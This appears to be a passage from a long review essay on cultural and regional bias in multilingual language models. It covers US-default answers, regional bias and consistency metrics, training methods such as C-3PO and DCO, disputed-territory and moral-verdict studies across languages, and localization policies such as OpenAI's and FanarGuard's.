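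*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often models assume an American setting in ordinary use, because it is based on real English queries to chatbots. The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and counted a response as biased if it assumed American laws, institutions or norms when the query gave no sign of a country. About 9% of responses did so. The lower rate is unsurprising, since many real queries, such as one about foods high in protein, have much the same answer everywhere. Some users were presumably American, so the assumption did them no harm.

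Ceron and colleagues found a higher overall rate of bias with web search (13.1%) than without it (9.1%). Search significantly reduced the bias only in Gemini. A search engine can find any country's tax rules, but the model still has to select which country to search for.

### Large countries and small ones

When several countries share a language, a model may favor some of them over others. Mor-Lan and colleagues measure this regional bias by comparing how often a locale's answers appear in a model's responses with how often they appear in the answer key:

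$$B_R(c) = \frac{m_c \,/\, \sum_k m_k}{d_c \,/\, \sum_k d_k}$$

Here *m*<sub>c</sub> is the number of questions on which the response includes the right answer for locale *c*, and *d*<sub>c</sub> is the corresponding count in the answer key, where answers shared by several locales count more. Each sum runs over all locales *k* that use the language, so the numerator is the locale's observed share and the denominator is its expected share. A score above 1 means the model over-represents the locale.

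Suppose ten questions in Portuguese have different answers in Brazil and Portugal, and a model gives Brazil's answer to eight and Portugal's to two. The observed shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the expected shares are 0.5 each. Dividing observed by expected gives scores of 1.6 for Brazil and 0.4 for Portugal. Mor-Lan and colleagues then average the scores' distances from 1 to get a single figure for the model, which here is 0.6.

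In Spanish, the models over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favored France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Even Australia and New Zealand scored poorly in English. Locales with more speakers generally scored higher, but with diminishing returns. A tenfold increase in speakers went with a rise of only 0.19 in the score. This relationship accounts for 41% of the variation between locales, so other factors, such as how much text each country has put online, could explain the rest.

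A tilt toward populous countries isn't obviously a fault. If a Spanish speaker gives no other clue, Mexico is a better guess than Honduras, because far more of the people who might be asking live there. LocQA's neutral score of 1 treats countries equally regardless of size, much as Choudhury and Deshpande's rule for choosing models treats small and large languages equally. A developer who wanted to answer the most users correctly would accept a strong tilt. But the errors would always fall on the same people. A model that answers for Mexico whenever a question is in Spanish will be wrong for Hondurans every time their answer differs, and they don't get more right answers on other questions to make up for it.

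### Why instruction tuning had opposite effects

Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared open models before and after instruction tuning. An untuned model may not respond to a question with an answer, so they first gave both versions three examples, all with universal answers, such as the largest ocean on Earth. Instruction tuning raised US bias in every model family and tended to reduce regional bias.

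The Portuguese example shows how both can happen at once. Assume that the American answers to the ten questions differ from the Brazilian and Portuguese ones. The model that gave eight Brazilian answers and two Portuguese ones has a regional bias of 0.6 and a US bias of 0. Suppose that, after being tuned to be more helpful, it lists the answers for Brazil, Portugal and the United States every time. The Brazilian and Portuguese answers now appear equally often, so its regional bias falls to 0. The American answer appears in every response, so its US bias rises to 1.

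The tuned models listed more answers. Across models, the increase in answers correlated very closely with the increase in US bias (0.95). Its correlation with the fall in regional bias was weaker (0.47) and could be due to chance. Mor-Lan and colleagues call the rise in US bias a "cultural alignment tax". That term may overstate the harm, since a user in Lisbon is better off with a list that includes Portugal than with a confident answer for Brazil. But a thorough answer in Portuguese doesn't need to include the American one, and the models added it far more often than the overlap would explain.

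### What changes when the user names the country

A model may answer a local question wrongly because it lacks the knowledge or because it fails to use knowledge it has. Veselovsky and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between these causes. They had found that GPT-4o gave the correct color of Japanese pumpkins only when the question mentioned Japan. In the experiment, they posed each question in English and in a local language (Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali), with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Each question had two options, one of them local. Some questions were about which of two names was more likely, for example, and others were about cities.

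The main measure, the explicit–implicit localization gap, is a model's performance in English with the country named minus its performance in the local language with no country named. For most of the seven models, the gap was more than 10 percentage points. It reached 68 points in Bengali for Aya-8b, a model built to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps. Gemma 2's was 22 points in the 27-billion-parameter version and 35 in the 9-billion one. The models had much of the local knowledge but didn't use it when language was the only clue.

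Models gave better local answers when the prompt named the user's country, but Veselovsky and colleagues found that a single local word before the question, such as the name of a dish, a city or the currency, greatly narrowed the gap. This suggests that longer conversations may cause fewer problems than isolated questions, because people tend to mention such details in them. Naming the United States also improved answers to questions in English, so English alone didn't reliably make the models assume an American user.

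The gap is a slightly awkward measure because the two conditions differ in both language and context. A model that reads Bengali badly will do worse in Bengali whatever it assumes about the user. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates the two effects by comparing questions about local culture with unrelated questions, in both English and the local language, across 13 locales and about 80 models.

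Suppose a model scores 80% in English and 65% in the local language on general questions, and 60% and 55% on cultural ones. Switching to the local language lowers its score by 15 points on general questions but only 5 on cultural ones, so it does 10 points better on cultural questions than its command of the language would predict. *The Masked Advantage* found an advantage of this kind in nearly all settings, although poor command of the language often hid it. Asking in the local language therefore seems to help a model retrieve local facts, even where the language is a poor guide to whose facts the user wants.

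One possible way to close the gap is to adjust a model's internal representations. Veselovsky and colleagues found preliminary evidence that a single adjustment can push a model's answers toward the culture associated with the prompt's language. This would help a Turkish speaker in Ankara, but it would also make the model more likely to give the Chinese student in Boston an answer suited to China.

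Naming the country doesn't fully solve the problem either. When Mor-Lan and colleagues put the locale before each LocQA question, American answers made up a larger share of the errors in the more accurate models. These models had apparently learned most of the local facts but still sometimes defaulted to American ones.

### When the user has already said who they are

Once the system knows where the user comes from, it has much less reason to infer this from language. In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) give the example of a model with a persona stating that the user is British. When the user asks a question about literature, the model answers Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish. They regard this as a failure to follow instructions, because the language of the question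 has overridden the persona.

To measure the problem, they took multiple-choice questions from BLEnD, removed the names of countries and put each question in eight languages. Each language had an associated country, such as Mexico for Spanish and Algeria for Arabic. They then treated the eight versions of a model's answer like the verdicts of eight judges and adapted Fleiss's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between judges:

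$$\kappa_S = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_o = \frac{1}{Nn(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j} n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)$$

*N* is the number of questions, *n* is the number of languages, and *n*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of languages in which the model gives answer *j* to question *i*. *P*<sub>o</sub> is the share of language pairs that give the same answer. *P*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, found by squaring each answer's share of all responses and adding the squares.

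If, on every question, the model chooses one option in six languages and another in two, then *P*<sub>o</sub> is (6 × 5 + 2 × 1)/(8 × 7) = 0.57. If it uses the four option letters equally often over the whole test, *P*<sub>e</sub> is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and the score is (0.57 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.43. A model that always picks option A gives the same answer in every language but scores 0, because its answer doesn't depend on the question.

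Resck and colleagues' adaptation puts each invalid answer, such as a reply that names none of the options, in its own category, so that it matches no other answer. Discarding invalid answers could make a model look more consistent just because it failed on the difficult questions.

Their training method, C-3PO, uses the model's own majority opinion as the target:

1. The model answers each training question in all eight languages. The questions name no country.
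2. The most common answer becomes the consensus, provided at least two languages share it and no other answer ties with it.
3. For each language, the researchers pair the consensus with an answer to avoid. Where the model disagreed with the consensus, this is the answer it gave. Otherwise, it is another option chosen at random.
4. They drop some questions so that the training doesn't correct certain languages much more often than others.
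5. They train the model to make the consensus more probable relative to the other answer in each pair, with all eight versions of a question in the same batch. This technique is called direct preference optimization.

The method needs no answer key, so it suits questions about everyday life, which may not have one right answer. The table shows results for three open models. The figures with a persona are averages over eight nationalities, and the last column shows how often the model chose the answer that matched the persona's country.

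| Model | Agreement, no persona | Agreement, with persona | Answers matching the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.309 → 0.405 | 0.324 → 0.409 | 42.4% → 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.409 → 0.484 | 0.424 → 0.473 | 49.9% → 43.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.581 → 0.658 | 0.618 → 0.664 | 58.4% → 55.9% |

Resck and colleagues report as their main result that training raised agreement by 0.07 to 0.10 without a persona. But their argument for consistency applies only to users with a stated persona, and they accept that adapting to the language is often appropriate for everyone else. The gains with a persona, 0.05 to 0.09 across all three models, are therefore the better test of their aim.

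Before any training, stating a persona raised agreement by less than 0.04, even though the wording was direct. The model was told, for instance, that it was a person from Mexico and should answer according to Mexican norms. A brief mention of nationality in a user's profile might have even less effect, though the experiment didn't test that.

The gains also appeared on questions without answer options. Agreement improved in 29 of 30 comparisons across models and language groups, 12 of them statistically significant. It remained low, partly because two free-form answers have to match closely to count as the same. For Gemma without a persona, agreement rose from 0.237 to 0.283.

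### Consistent answers to the wrong person

The last column of the table shows why agreement isn't enough. If a Mexican user asks in English, Spanish and Korean which sport is most popular, a model that gives the American answer all three times is consistent but ignores the persona. If it gives the Mexican answer in Spanish and the American one in English and Korean, it is inconsistent and follows the persona only once.

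Resck and colleagues call consistency and following the persona "orthogonal", meaning that a model can have either without the other. This is true when a model only partly succeeds, but if a question has one answer that fits the persona, a model that gives it in every language is also consistent. A model can be consistent without following the persona, so a developer who trains only for consistency may end up with a model that gives the same wrong answer in eight languages.

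Llama's results show that the risk is real. After training, its answers were more consistent with each other, but its score for following the persona fell by 6.8 percentage points. Its accuracy on the original BLEnD questions, which do name a country, also fell, from 69.8% to 62.0% for the eight countries in the training data and from 62.2% to 56.7% for others. The other two models lost at most 2.5 points on any of these tests.

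One possible reason is that the language of the question influenced Llama's choice of culture more than it influenced the other models', so training had a stronger tendency to override. Resck and colleagues compared the answers each model favored at successive layers and found that answers associated with the language's own country became much more common in later layers, especially in Llama. Another possible reason is that Llama officially supports only two of the eight languages. Both explanations are hypotheses, since the comparison involves just three models.

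A milder version of the training recovered most of the loss. It added up the probabilities the model gave each option across languages, with more weight on languages where the model was confident, and skipped questions where the top two options were close. Llama then matched the persona 48.2% of the time and scored 67.9% and 60.3% on the two groups of BLEnD questions, and agreement did not change significantly. Forcing a consensus on questions where the model did not clearly favor one option may have caused much of the loss, although this version changed several things at once.

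The consensus can also favor one country's answers. American answers were up to 4.1 percentage points more common among the training targets than among the original models' responses. The trained models didn't reproduce this shift, and no country's share of their answers moved by more than 1.2 points. But Resck and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately use the technique to impose one culture's answers, and they recommend using it only where a persona makes clear which culture the user expects.

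### Four defaults for one Spanish question

Most users never state a persona, so a developer still has to choose a default. If someone asks in Spanish for the emergency number and gives no other information, the system could guess the most likely country, list numbers for several countries, ask where the person is, or use location data from their device or internet connection.

| Default | Reply to a user in Madrid | Risk of error | Length | Privacy |
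|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 911 | High outside the countries that use 911 | One number | No extra data |
| List | 112 in Spain, 911 in Mexico, 123 in Colombia | Low for the countries listed | Up to 20 countries | No extra data |
| Ask | Which country are you in? | Low | A second exchange | The user chooses to reveal the country |
| Use location | 112 | Low if the location is correct and relevant | One number | The system needs the user's location |

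Whether to guess or ask depends on how good the guess is and what a mistake costs. If the guess is right with probability *p*, a wrong answer costs the user *E* and a follow-up question costs *D*, asking is better when

$$(1-p)E > D$$

Suppose a follow-up question takes ten seconds and a wrong answer to some minor question wastes a minute. If the system guesses correctly where 60% of users live, guessing wastes an average of 0.4 × 60 = 24 seconds, so the system should ask. If it is right for 95%, guessing wastes only 3 seconds on average, so guessing is better. With tax advice, a user could lose days to a mistake, so asking makes sense even when the guess is very likely to be right. The choice is harder for emergency numbers, because either a wrong number or a delay could be disastrous.

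Averages also don't show which users are most affected. Wang and Suresh point out that frequent questions may be a particular burden for newcomers and international students, who may not know the local terms needed to answer. But a guess based on language is also most likely to be wrong for these users, and they are often the least able to notice the error. A short question about the country is probably the smaller burden, provided the system remembers the answer.

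Listing answers for several countries avoids guessing where the user lives, but a list can't include every country. The countries that a model leaves out are likely to be those that LocQA found under-represented, so a user in Honduras may not find the right number. Long lists are also harder to read, as Wang and Suresh note.

Location data is nearly enough for choosing an emergency number, because the right number depends on where the caller is. It works less well for other questions. A Spaniard on holiday in Mexico needs the Mexican emergency number but Spanish tax rules, and a virtual private network can make someone in Madrid appear to be in Miami. Most of these questions require only the user's country, and collecting a precise position is a greater privacy risk because it can reveal where someone lives or which clinic they are visiting.

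The model also has to use the location once it has it, and Miao and colleagues' experiment with units of measurement showed that it may not. *MAPLE* (2026) addresses this by supplying metadata alongside the text during pre-training. Its test includes 1,700 questions that deliberately omit the country, each with one answer for a target country and a different one for a contrasting country.

Some systems may try to work out the user's country from smaller clues, such as a spelling or a shop's name. This spares the user a question, but it can be more intrusive than asking, because users don't know what the system has concluded about them and can't correct it. Ceron and colleagues say that balancing adapting to users against profiling them from limited cues is an open problem.

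Web developers faced a similar choice long before chatbots. Browsers send websites the user's preferred-language setting, and many sites used it to guess the user's country. *Is it a good idea to use the HTTP Accept-Language header*, guidance from the web standards body W3C, advises against relying on that setting alone. The setting may be only "German", which doesn't distinguish Germany from Austria or Switzerland. W3C accepts it as a first guess if users can change the result and the site remembers their choice.

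Wang and Suresh recommend that a model which answers for one country before it knows the user's location should name that country at the start. A chatbot could write, "In Mexico, dial 911; in Spain, 112. For another country, tell me which." This takes a few seconds to read and requires no personal data. A user in Madrid gets the right number, and a user in Bogotá knows that neither number is meant for Colombia. Wang and Suresh haven't tested whether people notice such labels, and noticing them matters most when someone is reading in a hurry.

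## Disputed facts, moral questions and the limits of adaptation

People agree that the question about body water is universal and the one about emergency numbers is locale-dependent, but they disagree about how to classify some other questions. Most people in Kyiv and most people in Moscow would probably say that "Which country does Crimea belong to?" has one right answer, but the two groups would give different answers. Some people will understand "Should a wife obey her husband?" as a question about right and wrong, and others as a question about local custom.

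### Who owns a territory?

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, built the first large test of how models answer questions about disputed territory in different languages. They took 251 territories from a Wikipedia list and asked, in English and in each claimant's main language, which claimant each territory belongs to. For Ceuta, a Spanish-held city on the North African coast, they asked in Spanish, Arabic and English whether it is a territory of Spain or Morocco. The full set has 726 questions in 49 languages.

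One country controls 161 of the territories. For these, let *Con* be the percentage of answers that name the controlling country when the question is in that country's language, and *Non* the percentage when it is in another claimant's language. The bias score is the relative difference between them:

$$\Delta = 100 \times \frac{\text{Con} - \text{Non}}{\text{Non}}$$

GPT-4 had a *Con* of 76.9 and a *Non* of 63.2, which gives a bias of about 22. A bias of 0 would mean that the controlling country did no better in its own language than in its rivals' languages. A small version of BLOOM had a bias of 115.

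The researchers then made GPT-4 begin each answer with a set phrase. "As a UN peacekeeper" lowered the bias to about 10, while "As a citizen of", followed by the name of a claimant, raised it to about 34. GPT-4 had assigned Crimea to Russia in Russian and to Ukraine in Ukrainian, but with the peacekeeper phrase it chose Ukraine in both languages. But on Taiwan and the Golan Heights, the phrase made GPT-4 give different answers in the claimants' languages, where its answers had previously matched.

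The test also forced a choice that a careful person might refuse to make. The question about the Golan Heights, "Is it a territory of Israel or Syria?", could mean "Who governs it?" or "Who has the legal right to it?" Israel governs the area, but most countries regard it as Syrian. GPT-4 chose Israel and added a note about Syria's recognized claim, but the note did not affect its score.

### Newer models and the war in Ukraine

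More recent models still answer differently in different languages. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 political issues. On the seven issues that were disputes between countries with different languages, the models reversed their position between the two sides' languages in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o mini, for example, supported Greece's claim to the Aegean islands in Greek and Turkey's in Turkish. The researchers translated 18 of the issues, and GPT-5's position differed from its English one on three of them and DeepSeek's on seven.

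A model can also be consistent because it always takes the same side. DeepSeek supported the Chinese government's position on Tibet and the South China Sea whatever the language or wording of the question. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that a Korean model backed Korea's position in East Asian disputes even when the question wasn't in Korean.

In the broadest study of current models, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages to rate their agreement with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine. The statements came in pairs. For instance, one blamed the full-scale war substantially on NATO's expansion, and its partner blamed Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Each model rated each statement ten times in each language, producing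 67,200 scores.

Chupilkin took the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements and subtracted the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. A model that averaged 20 out of 100 on the first group and 70 on the second would score −50. The three models together leaned toward Ukraine in every language, but by different margins:

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
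| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin (simplified script) | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The differences between languages resemble those between countries' governments and publics. Chupilkin matched each language to the countries where it is official. Answers leaned less toward Ukraine in the languages of countries where more people view Russia favorably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries). They leaned more toward Ukraine in the languages of countries that had given more aid relative to the size of their economies (0.71 in absolute value across 41 donors). The correlation with United Nations votes was weaker, at 0.38.

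Poor command of rare languages may explain part of this pattern. A model that barely understands a statement in Sango has little basis for agreeing or disagreeing strongly, so its score could drift toward zero. The study also relied on automatic translation and automatic checks. But poor command of a language can't easily explain the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian, since models have plenty of Russian text to learn from.

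Chupilkin suggests that wartime messaging in each language gets into the training data, though the study doesn't trace any of it there. If that is the cause, a model's answer in a language may partly reflect what governments and their media publish in that language, which can differ from what its speakers think.

### Moral verdicts in two languages

In an example from Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, a model judged a story about wealthy parents who refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict he has dated for six months. The model condemned the parents when the story was in English and sided with them when it was in Chinese.

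The difference could come from the language of the story or the language in which the model reasons, since many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. To separate the two, the researchers tested nine models on all four combinations of English or Chinese stories with English or Chinese reasoning. The models judged whether the narrator was in the wrong in 847 dilemmas from an American-dominated Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection.

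Changing the language of the story shifted the share of narrators that a model blamed by about 3.5 percentage points on average, and changing the language of the reasoning shifted it by about 7. The models were generally more lenient when both were in Chinese than when both were in English. But considerations such as harm, fairness and loyalty ranked in nearly the same order of influence on the verdicts, so the models applied similar priorities with different severity.

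These averages understate the effect of the story's language. Changing it reversed about as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language did, and in some models more, but the reversals went in both directions and partly cancelled out. The effect of the reasoning language is also hard to interpret. The instruction told a model that it was a native Chinese speaker, which may have prompted it to role-play, and the Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long as the English. When Li, Kang and De Bie told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

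### Do verdicts become more local?

A defender of cultural awareness might welcome these shifts, since a model that judges differently in Chinese may be applying Chinese norms. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 13 open models and six languages. One of its benchmarks contains moral dilemmas with judgments collected separately from speakers of each language. If models adopted the morals of each community, they should match Hindi speakers in Hindi about as well as they match English speakers in English.

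On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with speakers of the language, the models' answers to moral dilemmas scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Some of the gap may reflect dilemmas on which the speakers of a language disagree more among themselves. Even so, the models' Hindi answers didn't match those of Hindi speakers. Much of the variation between languages is therefore better described as error than as respect for local values.

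Models' support for human rights also varies by language. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right. The scenarios cover 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, each with a mild and a severe restriction, in normal times, civil unrest and natural disaster. The models responded in eight languages, and GPT-4.1 rated each response from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

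Most models were more willing to endorse restrictions in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, an old model, was the most extreme case, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi on a five-point scale. Small differences mean little, because two people who rated a sample of the responses gave the same score only 56% of the time. But a difference of nearly two points could turn a cautious objection into approval.

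### One answer everywhere

A developer who wants to do better could aim to give the same answer everywhere, local answers everywhere, or local answers within fixed limits. Two cases help compare these approaches. In the first, people in Kyiv, Moscow and Crimea ask which country Crimea belongs to. In the second, a gay teenager in an Arab country asks a chatbot, in Arabic, whether there is something wrong with him.

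Li, Haider and Callison-Burch argue that a system should give the same answer about a territorial dispute in every language. People can accept that wedding customs differ between cultures, but rival claims to the same land can't all be right. A system that tells each side what it seems to want to hear also deepens the division between them. Users are unlikely to notice that the answers differ, because someone who asks in Russian doesn't see the answer in Ukrainian.

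A chatbot could give the same answer in every language without picking a side. It could say that Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014 and that most countries regard it as part of Ukraine. Both statements are true, and they separately answer the two questions that the multiple-choice test combined. Some users in Moscow would still object to the second statement, even though it accurately reports what other countries think.

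The position also benefits the teenager, who would learn, as a teenager in Amsterdam would, that being gay isn't an illness. But a reply written with Amsterdam in mind might also suggest that he talk to his parents or a teacher, which could put him in danger. The two teenagers need the same information but different advice.

Another problem with uniform moral verdicts is that somebody has to choose them. A single answer on abortion or the role of religion in politics would spread one developer's view around the world. OpenAI gives a similar reason for not training its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, saying that it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

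### Local answers everywhere

The best argument for local answers is that communities are entitled to their own moral views and that no developer stands outside all cultures. Taylor's criticism that supposedly neutral standards come from one culture applies fully here. In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) add a practical argument, based on their work on Arabic models, that users may tolerate a factual error as a minor fault but often experience a violation of their norms as harmful or alienating.

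The Crimean case shows that this position can't always be applied. To give someone in Crimea the local answer, the system first has to decide which country that person is in, which is what the person asked. In the earlier notation, the right answer *r*(*q*, *c*) depends on the locale *c*, but here *c* is the subject of *q*. For users in Kyiv and Moscow, the system could identify the locale, but it would then assert contradictory claims as fact.

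The position is dangerous for the teenager. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a test of whether models' answers are appropriate to Arabic culture, places LGBTQ+ topics in a category called "prohibited conduct and vice", together with alcohol, drugs and gambling. A chatbot that followed this norm would tell him that something is wrong with him. Respect for the user can't justify that reply, because the norm belongs to other people and it harms him.

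A defender of adaptation might answer that a user who disagrees with his community is still a member of it, and that a foreign company has no business taking his side against it. But the community's members also disagree with one another. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) objects that developers who align models to a single "Arabic culture" push aside the differences between Arab regions. The same objection applies to ignoring differences within a town or a family.

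*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports answers to a World Values Survey question on whether it is justified for a man to beat his wife. In New Zealand 91% said that it is never justified, and in Tajikistan 23% did. A chatbot that gave the majority's answer would tell a beaten woman in Tajikistan that her husband might have had good reason. It would also ignore the nearly one in four people surveyed there who said that beating is never justified, and she may agree with them.

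### Local answers within fixed limits

The third position lets answers vary but holds some things constant, usually factual accuracy and human rights. It depends on distinguishing between reporting a norm and endorsing it. An answer could state that most people where the user lives disapprove of homosexuality, if that is true, but could not add the judgment that the user should be ashamed.

The teenager does best under this approach. The chatbot can tell him that he isn't ill while taking account of the local law, his family's likely reaction and the safest way to find support. This requires detailed cultural knowledge, which the chatbot uses to help him rather than to correct him. On Crimea, the chatbot gives every reader the same facts about control and recognition, but it can adapt the place names and the amount of historical background to the reader.

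Health advice that conflicts with custom can work the same way. Suppose a Muslim user who takes insulin asks about fasting during Ramadan. Going without food while taking insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and a system should say so in every language. It can add that Islamic teaching generally exempts people whom fasting would harm, and that a doctor may be able to adjust treatment for someone who still wants to fast. The reply would be just as accurate without the religious context, but the user could dismiss it more easily. Omitting the danger to avoid offence could lead to the user's death.

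Sometimes the aim should stay the same across languages while the means of reaching it vary. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) draws on consultations with speakers of many languages about gender-inclusive wording. Speakers of Norwegian and Vietnamese considered gender-neutral constructions simple, but a Russian speaker thought they might cause offence. A developer can require models to address people respectfully in every language without using the English solution in all of them.

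Rights are harder to apply than to list. The Universal Declaration doesn't mention sexual orientation, and governments disagree about whether its ban on discrimination covers it. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* reports that two of its authors checked 150 survey answers against the declaration and agreed on 88% of them. They disagreed mainly about gender equality and discrimination, where developers most need the limit to be clear.

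Critics can also say that a human rights limit is really a Western limit. Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They had five older models answer the World Values Survey, measured how closely the answers resembled those of rich Western democracies, and counted how many of the answers violated the declaration. BLOOM, the least Western model, had the most violations at 15.6%, and GPT-4 had the fewest at 11.9%. But Llama 3, which also leaned Western, had the second most at 14.7%. Llama 3 did worst when judged by the Arab Charter on Human Rights, while BLOOM did better than GPT-3.5.

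So being Western didn't consistently go with respecting rights in these models. However, the differences are small, and three of the five models tested also did most of the judging.

A written limit may also fail in practice. If a model is more willing to endorse restrictions on rights in Hindi than in English, as Samway and colleagues found, the same instruction to respect human rights may protect Hindi speakers less. Developers who adopt this position would have to check the limits in each language. Even so, this position is the only one of the three that gives an acceptable reply in both cases.

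### Who sets the limits?

OpenAI has adopted a version of the third position. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes the company's plans to adapt ChatGPT for different countries, starting with a pilot for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, sets the limits. OpenAI says it won't allow its models in any deployment to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or to be used to erode civic participation.

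OpenAI makes further promises about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires an omission, ChatGPT will tell the user what type of information is missing and why. People should also have easy access to trustworthy information that is critical to their safety, which would help both the teenager and the user who takes insulin.

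The promise about facts would allow the two-part answer on Crimea and rule out separate versions for Kyiv and Moscow. But OpenAI makes this promise only for its own consumer products. A government that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model must still follow the rules for all deployments, but the chatbot could present a one-sided national history without enabling persecution or surveillance.

Some governments want to adapt more than a model's language. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* describes plans for a model that is fluent in the Emirati dialect and may have content restrictions. G42's chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. According to one person who worked on the project, the UAE hopes the chatbot will follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI would still offer the global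 version there, adjusted where Emirati law prohibits certain content. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) had already called the extent of such customization one of the big questions about OpenAI's work with governments.

OpenAI's staff write the Model Spec and consider outside feedback. For one revision, OpenAI ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules. The company acknowledged that these studies didn't yet reflect broad perspectives.

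The human rights limit has a more public origin, but it can also be disputed. The United Nations had 58 members when it adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, and most of Africa was under colonial rule. African, Arab and Southeast Asian governments have since written their own charters. Zhou and colleagues say these share the declaration's commitment to dignity and equality, though the Arab and Southeast Asian charters put more weight on state sovereignty and local values. This weakens the charge that the core principles are only Western. But governments wrote the charters, and minorities often need protection from governments.

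Qatar's Fanar project made nearly the opposite choice to OpenAI. Fanar is a family of Arabic-centred models, and FanarGuard is a filter that checks their answers. It scores each answer separately for safety and for fit with norms widely recognized in Arab societies, on subjects such as gender roles, sexuality, blasphemy and politics. The filter's operator sets the lowest acceptable score. OpenAI says localization must not change the facts, but Fatehkia and colleagues hold that in conversation, fit with a culture's values takes precedence over factual accuracy.

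Several groups helped decide what counts as a violation. The researchers began with conversations in which Fanar's users had marked an answer as contrary to Arab norms, and sorted these by topic. Language models then wrote training examples and scored them. The models that developed the scoring rules and acted as judges came from Chinese, American and Canadian companies. Three bilingual annotators, recruited through a local company, rated the answers in the final test.

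The filter's scores differed from the annotators' average by 0.79 points on a five-point scale, about as much as the annotators differed from one another, so it reproduces their judgments fairly well. However, Fatehkia and colleagues chose not to model differences within Arab societies, and starting from user reports makes some of those differences hard to see. A user who found an answer too liberal could report it and so help to define the norm, while a gay user who was relieved by the same answer had no reason to report anything.

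## What training for consistency does to local answers

Training a model to give the same answer in every language about how much of the body is water might also make it give the same emergency number in every language, even if its developer wants the number to vary by place. Han and colleagues tested four ways of aligning languages and found that all four improved answers to universal questions and worsened answers to local ones. But a 2026 comparison by Qi and colleagues found large gains in consistency with little harm to local knowledge.

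### Why the aims compete inside one model

A model stores what it learned from Greek and English text in the same parameters, so an adjustment that corrects one answer can change others. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) measured how much factual knowledge overlaps between languages in models trained on two. Switching off neurons (the small computing units of a network) that mattered for recalling a fact in one language hurt recall of that fact in the other language more than switching off neurons for an unrelated fact did, so the two languages must share some of their storage. But switching off the neurons identified in the language being tested usually hurt recall much more, so they share only part of it.

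Local facts may also be easier for this training to overwrite. The percentage of the human body that is water probably appears in a model's training data in dozens of languages, but a Greek school custom may appear only in a few Greek documents.

Many alignment methods also use English answers or English representations as the target for other languages, because models tend to be most accurate in English. That is sensible for the water question, but it can replace the right answer to a local question with an American one.

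The mathematics of one method shows how this happens. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, introduced direct consistency optimization (DCO), which trains a model towards a blend of its answers in two languages. If translation is perfect, the target is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\,\cdot\,\rho(y' \mid x')^{\beta}$$

Here ρ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and *x*′ and *y*′ are the same question and answer in the other language. The exponent β sets how much weight the other language gets. The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The first factor keeps the new model close to the original, and the second moves it towards the original model's answers in the other language.

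Suppose that in Greek a model gives the correct figure for body water a probability of 0.4 and a wrong figure 0.6, while in English it gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With β = 1, the products are 0.36 and 0.06, so after normalizing, the correct figure's probability in Greek rises to 0.86. Now suppose that when asked for the emergency number in Greek, the model gives 112 a probability of 0.6 and 911 a probability of 0.4, while in English it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the probability of the right number for Greece falls to 0.14. The formula treats both questions the same way because it has no term for whether a question has the same answer everywhere.

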